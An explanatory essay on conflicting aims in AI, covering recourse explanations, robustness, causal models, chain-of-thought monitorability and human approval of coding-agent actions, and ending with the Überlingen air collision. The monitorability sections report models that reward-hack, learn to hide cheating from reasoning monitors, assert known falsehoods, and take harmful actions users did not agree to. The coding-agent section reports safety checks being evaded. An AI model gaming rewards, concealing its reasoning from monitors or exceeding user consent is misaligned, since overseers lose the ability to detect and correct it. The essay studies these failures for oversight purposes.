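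The conflict can then appear in a simple model. Suppose a lender gives each applicant up to 100 points for repayment record and up to 100 for savings, and approves totals of at least 150. An applicant can raise one of the two scores by up to 30 points. Applicants with a total of 130 need 20 more. One with 100 for repayment and 30 for savings can only raise savings, while one with the scores reversed can only raise repayment. The applicants between these two form an unbroken line, and each can succeed by changing one score, so the advice has to switch from savings to repayment somewhere along it.

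If the lender could recommend a mixture, such as 10 points of each for an applicant with 65 and 65, the advice could change gradually along the line. This lender faces a conflict only because of the rule that an explanation should name a single change, which was meant to make explanations more useful.

### What popular attributions miss

Some popular attribution methods have a further weakness that has nothing to do with stability. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

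- **Completeness:** the features' numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over a reference set, called the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the number that its own function would get alone.

These properties sound like good bookkeeping, but they can make an explanation useless for recourse. With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be

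$$\varphi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. If a model scores an applicant at 0.4 and the average is 0.6, the attribution is $-0.2$ whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score or lower it. The number compares the applicant with the average and contains nothing about what happens if the applicant changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether increasing a feature would help or hurt. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models where it hurts, of correctly concluding that it hurts. Let the specificity be the corresponding probability for models where it helps. Then

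$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves one half on each, so using the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing. This is because changing how a model behaves far from the person can give the feature any attribution, while leaving the model's behaviour near that person the same. The proof needs a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, as neural networks are, and a baseline that includes some inputs outside the person's neighbourhood.

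This is a worst-case result, and a method with no guarantee might still do well on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For one family of simple curves with random coefficients, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and found that, for recourse, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

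Cheon and colleagues found similar problems in lending, where companies often use SHAP or LIME to choose which reasons to list when they refuse an applicant. They trained a logistic regression model on credit data for 5,842 people and used each method to list four features for each person the model refused. 92.7% of the LIME explanations and 77.3% of the SHAP explanations contained no single feature that the person could change to win approval.

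These failures are not all due to the methods. Of the people refused, 22.2% could not have won approval through any change that the researchers considered possible, and another 36.8% would have had to change several features at once, so even a perfect list of single features would not have helped 59% of them. Among the remaining 41%, SHAP listed at least one feature that would have worked for roughly 55% of people, and LIME did so for about 18%. Both rates are still poor for a document meant to help people reapply.

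### Ways round the theorem

The theorem applies to explanations that give each person a single arrow, so a developer can avoid it by offering several options. The photo website could tell a user at 0.3 to raise the score by 0.7 or lower it by 1.3. Both amounts change smoothly as the score changes, and every rejected user can manage at least one. If the website listed only the options within a user's reach, the option to lower the score would disappear abruptly once the score passed 0.2. The website should therefore list both options, with the size of each change, and let users judge what they can do.

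Fokkema and colleagues also suggest explaining the decision in terms of more abstract features. The website's advice could be "increase the contrast", where contrast is the absolute difference in brightness. The website accepts any contrast of at least 1, which is a convex rule, so this advice is both stable and useful. It works because users can see that they could lighten or darken the background. A bank's model may have no feature that summarises its decisions so simply.

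Another reply is to accept the jumps. Fokkema and colleagues argue that the main aim in recourse is to provide a change that works, and that stability is secondary. Counterfactual explanations already work this way. They always point towards a working change if one is within reach, and under fairly weak conditions they jump only where two or more accepted points are equally close.

Such ties can be rare even when many people are near one. In a simple case, where photo scores are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and users within 0.01 of each other count as similar, only 1% of rejected users have a similar neighbour who gets the opposite advice. But a more complicated model can have many ties, and Fokkema and colleagues note that in extreme cases everyone could be close to one. A developer could measure how many users are near a tie before deciding that the jumps in advice are acceptable.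 If the jumps are rare, I would accept them, because it is better for two similar people to get different advice that works than for one of them to get none.

Cheon and colleagues propose reporting a responsiveness score for each feature, which is the share of the possible changes to that feature that would lead to approval. Other features change only as a consequence. In one of their examples, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for the number of loans is $2/3$. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

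On the photo website, the score for brightness difference is $1/6$ in the middle range and rises smoothly to $1/2$ at the edges, assuming all changes within reach are equally likely. The score never jumps or reaches zero, which the theorem allows because the score has no direction. A user learns that changing the brightness difference can work, but not whether to increase or decrease it.

A list of responsive features should also include the direction and amount of change needed, because these can be hard for applicants to guess. On another lending dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom the only income change that could lead to approval was a cut of at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of the available credit and would have been approved at 66%, but not at 55%.

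Calculating responsiveness takes many queries to the model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend testing the model directly. Once someone has stated exactly what they want to know, this can be more reliable than interpreting an attribution. Calculating responsiveness also identifies people whom no change would help, so the lender can tell them.

### Robust models and the cost of recourse

The theorem is about the robustness of the explanation, which is separate from the robustness of the model. On the photo website, the explanation has to jump or fail at a score of zero, even though that is where the decision is hardest to overturn (it takes a change of 1).

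Robustness of the model conflicts with recourse more directly. Suppose a security rule requires the model to give the same answer for every input within a distance $r$ of a rejected applicant. Any change that wins approval must then be larger than $r$. If the applicant can move by at most $\delta$, the rule leaves room for recourse only when

$$r < \delta.$$

This holds no matter how the developer trains the model. An attacker who falsifies an application and a customer who pays off a debt may change the inputs by the same amount, and the model receives only the inputs.

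Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) measured the effect in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks on data about 1,000 German credit applicants, 48,842 American adults and 18,876 defendants released on bail. They used adversarial training, which defends a model by training it on altered examples, and varied the largest change it guards against, $\varepsilon$, from 0 to 0.3. They then searched for recourse with several standard methods.

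People always had to move farther to achieve recourse with the adversarially trained models, and the gap grew with $\varepsilon$. Validity, the share of people for whom the method returned a change that worked, also fell, reaching zero on average for $\varepsilon$ above 0.2. Making the networks deeper or wider changed neither result much.

People may still have had recourse where the figure fell to zero, because Krishna and colleagues gave the search methods limited resources, and a method that stops too early can miss a change that exists. Their mathematical results are also weaker than the experiments. The bounds on cost limit how far the two kinds of model can differ, but they don't establish that recourse has a higher cost for the robust one. The result on validity favours the ordinary model only under a condition, which held for more than 90% of the test cases.

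Krishna and colleagues suggest letting users choose to give up some robustness in return for easier recourse. This would be hard to do safely because a lender uses one model for many applicants and an attacker would also choose the less robust version.

Recourse that requires larger changes from the applicant is not always worse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) starts from the rule that people with very similar features should receive the same decision. If an applicant finds a counterfactual very close to their own case, the model has broken this rule and the applicant has grounds to contest the decision. Recourse that requires only a very small change can therefore be a sign that the original decision was arbitrary.

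"Robust recourse" usually has a third meaning, which is that the recommended change still works if something else turns out differently. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) tested this with missing data. Advice from methods designed for robustness generally worked more often than advice from other methods, but all the robust methods recommended larger changes than a method that only minimised the size of the change. A larger change can take a person well past the threshold, which leaves a margin for error.

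### Would a causal model help?

*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a general account of why such aims conflict. It argues that each aim requires a model to stay the same under certain changes. For fairness, the model must stay the same when a protected attribute such as age changes; for privacy, when one person's record enters or leaves the training data; and for robustness, when the model moves to a new environment. Explainability requires the model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. Trade-offs appear when these demands are incompatible with each other or with accuracy.

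Their remedy is a causal model, which represents how each variable affects the others. A developer can use it to block only the harmful routes by which a variable influences a prediction. For example, a hospital could stop age from influencing a prediction through a patient's type of insurance, while still allowing its influence through laboratory results.

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this by simulating 6,000 patients at three hospitals, where a model predicts who will be readmitted within 30 days. Age affects readmission both directly and through laboratory results and insurance, but the researchers treat only the laboratory route as legitimate. The data also includes an imaging artefact that differs between hospitals but has no effect on readmission.

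The study compared five methods: ordinary prediction, noise added to every feature for privacy, a fairness penalty, a fully causal model, and a partly causal method trained on data from varied hospitals. The fully causal model, which used only laboratory results and the hospital's identity, scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The partly causal method was the most robust when tested on a hospital left out of its training. The noise and the fairness penalty both reduced accuracy.

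The simulation shows that a blunt remedy can harm more than it needs to, and that knowing the causes can prevent this. It doesn't show how often that happens, because Binkyte and colleagues used one artificial set of equations and gave the causal model the true causal graph. They acknowledge this, and two features of the scoring also favoured their approach:

- They measured explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital. The causal model used nothing else, so it scored 100% automatically.
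- They measured fairness and privacy through the same variable, insurance, so removing it improved both scores at once.

The accuracy comparison was uneven too. Insurance strongly affects readmission in the simulated data, so dropping it should have made predictions worse. But the hospital's identity also helps to predict readmission, and only the causal model received it directly. The other models had to infer it from the artefact.

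None of this affects the theorem of Fokkema and colleagues. The simulation does not measure whether an explanation points towards a change that works, or whether similar patients receive similar explanations. Causal knowledge can alter which changes count as possible, but the definition of recourse sensitivity already allows for limits on them. Fokkema and colleagues expect the impossibility to hold for many causal models, though not all.

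Suppose a causal analysis of the worked example found that only raising the score was a real improvement, and the system stopped accepting low scores. "Raise the score" would then be stable advice that worked for everyone who still had recourse. But people below $-0.2$ could no longer reach an accepted score, so the conflict would end only because they had lost their recourse. If both directions are real improvements, causal knowledge gives no reason to remove either, and the conflict remains. Binkyte and colleagues also accept that some tensions cannot be fully resolved.

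Causal knowledge is more useful for making recourse last. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when many applicants follow the advice they are given and the lender then retrains its model on the new data. The threshold can move, so people who followed the advice may be refused again. The researchers proved that this can happen when the recommended action depends on variables that do not cause the outcome, or changes them. They suggest that lenders advise applicants to change only variables that do cause it.

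## Model reasoning that is safe to show and reasoning that is useful to monitors

Feature attributions explain a decision by analysing the model from outside. Many language models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this resembles an explanation of their own. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI says it trains for this reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

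Developers check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, often by having another AI model monitor it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, testers instructed the model to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked. Nobody could have known from the answers alone whether the model was mistaken. In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but asserted them anyway, partly because it classed them as low-harm.

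People want a model's written reasoning to be visible to users and regulators, to contain nothing harmful or private, and to remain honest evidence of what the model is doing. These demands conflict whenever the honest content is unfit to show. If a user asks how to make a poison, the model may work through dangerous details before it refuses. If a model cheats on a task, honest reasoning has to mention the cheating.

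### What happens when training penalises bad reasoning

A developer could try to make the reasoning presentable by penalising bad content during training. But a model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the bad behaviour or by no longer mentioning it. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses 0.5 if its reasoning admits to cheating. If honest work passes 40% of the time and cheating always passes, the average rewards are:

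- 0.4 for honest work
- 0.5 for cheating that the reasoning admits
- 1 for cheating that the reasoning leaves out.

A larger penalty makes admitted cheating less rewarding than honest work, but unmentioned cheating still gets a reward of 1. Training therefore tends to remove the admissions that would warn a monitor, while the cheating continues.

An OpenAI experiment published in March 2025 showed that this can happen. As a result, OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning directly during training, according to its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*.

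A later experiment by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, shows that training can ruin the evidence a monitor relies on. They trained a small language model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the tests it could see and for avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, and a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. The same monitor wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other answers, so an answer it flagged was less likely to involve cheating than one it didn't flag. This was a deliberately bad case, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

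Other studies found that reasoning can become less informative even when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open-source models that learned to cheat. When the researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models still cheated, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This is plausibly because the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged writing about it.

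Training a model to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run, can also make its reasoning somewhat less complete or readable. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in this way and had an AI judge score its reasoning from 0 to 4 on those qualities. On a set of hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The loss was modest, but it came from an ordinary efficiency measure, not from training the model to hide anything.

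### Rewards that touched the reasoning by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their training rewards sometimes mistakenly depended on models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how this happened at OpenAI. In some training runs, the AI graders that score a record of the model's work could also see its reasoning. OpenAI lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller ones. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

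A technical error at Anthropic exposed the model's reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6, and an older model, Opus 4, was affected because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid such training. These errors did little to weaken Anthropic's published safety argument because its risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning.

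OpenAI's finding limits what one can conclude from the March 2025 experiment. Some exposure to a grader need not cause measurable harm, especially if the grader scores something other than whether the reasoning looks acceptable. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would cause harm, and it has kept its policy.

Errors like these are cheap to look for. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward system receives. If a fraction $s$ of episodes is affected, the chance of seeing at least one is

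$$1 - (1-s)^{100}.$$

This is more than 99.9% for the 8% error and at most about 1% for the smaller error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. A developer can find rarer errors automatically by changing only the reasoning in many examples and checking whether the reward changes.

Outsiders can't run these checks. Redwood Research's article on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning free of such pressure, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had not. Redwood specialises in this subject and had heard about OpenAI's efforts from people in the field, yet it still missed the problem. An ordinary customer or regulator has little hope of noticing it without a disclosure.

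### Hiding the reasoning and showing a summary

If developers leave a model's reasoning untrained, it may contain things they do not want to show users. One answer is to keep the raw reasoning for monitors and give users a cleaned-up summary. OpenAI did this in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. It wanted to avoid training the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered result. It also cited competitive advantage. Rivals can use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models.

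Anthropic at first showed more of its models' reasoning. Its paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model whose reasoning people could read. With Claude 4, released the month after the paper, Anthropic began to summarise long reasoning. By contrast, anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read everything it writes, so Anwar and colleagues, who do not work at OpenAI, could study the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

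Keeping the raw reasoning for the developer and showing users a summary can give the developer honest evidence and users a clean text, but users can no longer check the summary against the reasoning. Suppose a coding agent admits in its raw reasoning that it skipped a test, and the summary describes the work as finished. The developer's monitor can catch this, but the customer who relies on the code cannot. A summary may also give users false confidence, because it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

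Developers do publish extracts of reasoning, such as the examples OpenAI added to the Astra system card on 9 September 2026, which show the model reasoning about its grading. These help readers understand what the monitors flag, but OpenAI chose them, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common such reasoning is. An outside reviewer with access to a random sample of raw reasoning could make that estimate, much as METR checked the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report. The sample would have to exclude or mask private details, since reasoning often repeats what users put in their prompts.

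Showing a model's raw reasoning to everyone carries a risk besides exposing harmful content. If customers can see the reasoning, the developer has a commercial reason to train the model to make it polite, tidy and reassuring, and that training can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence for monitors. Hiding it from customers removes this incentive. This is a reasonable safety argument for hiding the reasoning from the public, but not from auditors.

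### Reasoning that becomes less informative as models improve

Leaving a model's reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it useful to monitors. It is most useful when the model cannot do a hard task without writing out the steps and has little control over what it writes, but both conditions are weakening.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models had little control over their written reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic treats similar test results for Mythos 5.1 as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. In June, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models'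 reasoning.

Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

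Part of this change comes from models becoming more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces it to several stages of development. Models that are better at predicting text after initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture add to this. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and asks all leading developers to publish how skill at predicting text relates to what their models can do without written reasoning.

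This makes it harder to tell whether models are behaving better. As Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, observes, they may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If $b$ is the share of tasks with serious misbehaviour and $d$ is the chance that a monitor detects it, then, ignoring false alarms,

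$$\text{flags per task} = b \times d.$$

The flags would halve if either $b$ or $d$ halved. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so the improvement is probably real. But its size is uncertain to the extent that the flags depend on reading the reasoning. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

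OpenAI's disclosure also follows a recommendation that its chief scientist helped to write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring the reasoning as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The paper also asked developers to report on monitorability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. However, reporting a decline does not stop it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that gains in capability should not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Under that requirement, a decline could hold up a release.

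### Whether better training could remove the conflict

Anwar and colleagues tried to restore honest reasoning by training for it. Their method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the answer, without judging whether the content is good or bad. For a prompt $x$, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and answer. A pair with reasoning $z$ and answer $o$ earns

$$r = \frac{1}{|o|}\left[\log \pi(o \mid x, z) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o \mid x, z_k)\right)\right],$$

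where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, $|o|$ is the answer's length and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are all the samples of reasoning for that prompt. Suppose there are two samples and the answer is one token (a word or part of a word) long. If its probability is 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the reward is zero. Bland reasoning that would fit any answer therefore earns nothing.

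The full method also limits how far the model can change which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning. The table shows the cheating model's average results as approximate counts per 1,000 answers.

| Version of the model | Cheating answers | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a monitor | 863 | 12 | 851 | 4 | 112 |
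| Retrained without the limit | 107 | 58 | 49 | 179 | 207 |
| Retrained with the limit | 266 | 99 | 167 | 29 | 486 |

The full method reduced undetected cheating by about four-fifths and kept false alarms fairly low. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from the model cheating less. If it had cheated as often as before, about 540 cases would still have gone undetected, even with the better detection rate. Without the limit, the model cheated least but also failed most of the problems, and about three-quarters of the alerts were false.

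The method also recovered some of what gpt-oss-120b had lost when it learned to reason briefly. On the science questions, it restored 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24% of the lost score and kept 73% of the reduction. Better training can therefore improve the trade-off between length and readability, but it has not removed it.

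These results suggest that a ban on all training of the reasoning would be too broad. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable encourages the model to leave things out, whereas rewarding it for being informative encourages the model to include them. But Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning, and the monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheating. With present technology, clean and honest reasoning conflict when a developer tries to get both from one text by penalising bad content. Using separate texts avoids most of this conflict but requires trusting the developer.

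An objection to this whole effort is that written reasoning was never a full record of the model's computation. Anwar and colleagues describe it as an intermediate product that training shapes to help the model produce a good answer. It can leave out what influenced the answer or justify a decision after the fact. Anthropic found examples when it used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one conversation, simulated to span many months, an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported an emotionally dependent user. The tool's readings described the conversation as a graded exercise, but the possibility of a test appeared in the written reasoning only briefly and much later. In other cases, the model seemed to have settled on a harmful action before it reasoned at length about whether to take it. Anthropic looked mostly at transcripts its monitors had already flagged, so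 these cases do not show how often this happens, and the tool's translations may be wrong.

The objection is right about reassuring reasoning but weaker against incriminating reasoning. The monitor of the retrained model catches 37.4% of cheating and wrongly flags 3.9% of other answers. If 1% of answers involve cheating, an alert raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 9%, which is enough to justify a closer look. The absence of an alert lowers it only to about 0.65%. A developer can therefore use the reasoning to find problems, but should not offer clean reasoning as strong evidence that there are none.

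OpenAI concludes from Astra's results that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Tools that read internal activity are one candidate, but Redwood Research warns that training against their readings would make them unreliable too. Penalising a model whenever such a tool detects deception could produce a model that deceives in ways the tool misses. Developers therefore have to keep at least some of the evidence out of the reward.

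## Human approval and speed: coding agents and the Überlingen collision

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can raise an alarm, but someone still has to act on it. A stricter safeguard is to have a person approve each action before it takes effect. This adds latency, the delay between proposing an action and executing it, so requiring human approval can conflict with requiring speed. People who have to approve many actions quickly also tend to stop reading them, which makes their approval useless as a safeguard.

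### What users did with permission requests

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they receive more requests.

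The approval rate alone does not prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests that people think about a request when it describes a whole piece of work. But someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% does not show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

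In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all such requests turned off.

### A test with planted commands

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a test environment where, partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

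The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

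Requiring approval from both the check and the person for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The people stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, and a second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers miss the same things.

People also became less vigilant during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The automated check performed equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare people who saw it early with others who saw it late. Some of the drop may be because people who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach the later requests.

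Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it benefits when customers let Claude work longer without stopping. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system. The study also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's earlier post reported that its check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from its own employees. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily, but the study provides little evidence about reviewers with time, responsibility and something to lose.

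Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety system did not flag.

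### What the automated check leaves to people

Anthropic calls the automated alternative "auto mode". Actions that only read files run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without one, because the user can review and reverse them later. Most other actions go to a classifier. Its first stage gives a fast yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

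In the earlier post, Anthropic reported testing this design on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. Outside testers also found attacks that got past the check, and Anthropic strengthened it in response.

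Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but defended the change on the grounds that few people do. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. Large business customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change this. In October it announced that the default would extend to most Claude apps.

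People still decide what the agent should do and which actions it may never take. They can also answer when Claude asks for permission after a block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

### How a reviewer falls behind

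Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can handle only a limited number of requests an hour. Suppose a reviewer takes an average of one minute to check an action, or 60 an hour, while a group of agents proposes 120 an hour. The backlog grows by 60 actions every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 480 actions are waiting, and the last has another eight hours to wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the result is idle agents instead of a growing backlog.

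A reviewer who can keep up on average still causes delays, because requests sometimes arrive close together. The standard single-server model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary randomly, and that one reviewer takes the requests in order. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the reviewer can handle $\mu$, the average delay, including the review itself, is

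$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \quad \text{for } \lambda < \mu.$$

With $\mu$ at 60 an hour, the delay depends heavily on how many of the 120 actions go to the reviewer.

| Actions reviewed per hour | Share of all 120 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 54 | 45% | 10 minutes |
| 24 | 20% | 100 seconds |
| 12 | 10% | 75 seconds |

Going from 54 reviews an hour to 24 cuts the work by just over half but the delay by five-sixths. A further cut to 12 saves only another 25 seconds, because the review itself takes a minute. A team that wants short delays should therefore keep its reviewers well below full capacity, but it gains little by reducing their work to almost nothing.

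The team could also review all 120 actions faster or hire more reviewers. To bring the average delay down to 100 seconds, a single reviewer would have to spend about 23 seconds on each action, which risks the inattention that Anthropic measured. Three reviewers sharing one queue could spend a full minute on each action and keep the average delay to about 87 seconds. At these volumes, a company can partly resolve the conflict between approval and speed by paying for more reviewers, but the number of agents can grow much faster than a company can hire.

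The remaining choice is which actions to review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic published the article to promote auto mode, but its examples show where experienced users still want a human check. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

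If a model chooses which actions a person reviews, the reviewer never sees the dangerous ones that the model mistakes for routine. A rule based on simple categories, such as sending every deletion from a live database to a person, is safer. It also sends some harmless actions for review, but it does not depend on a model's judgement of what the user meant.

Choosing the right actions to review does not prevent fatigue either. In Anthropic's test, vigilance had fallen to about 5% by the 50th action, which a reviewer who sees 24 an hour would reach in a little over two hours. People may tire more slowly when each request clearly matters, but a careful team would still rotate its reviewers and occasionally insert a harmless fake request to check whether they catch it.

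### The Überlingen collision

An aircraft in flight cannot wait for an answer the way a coding agent usually can. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, published the official account in 2004 as *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*.

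Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic collision-warning system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and calculates when they will come closest. At high altitude, it first warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate, so that when one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

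The aircraft were both flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The last minute went as follows.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is starting to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
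| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Both aircraft descended because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS.

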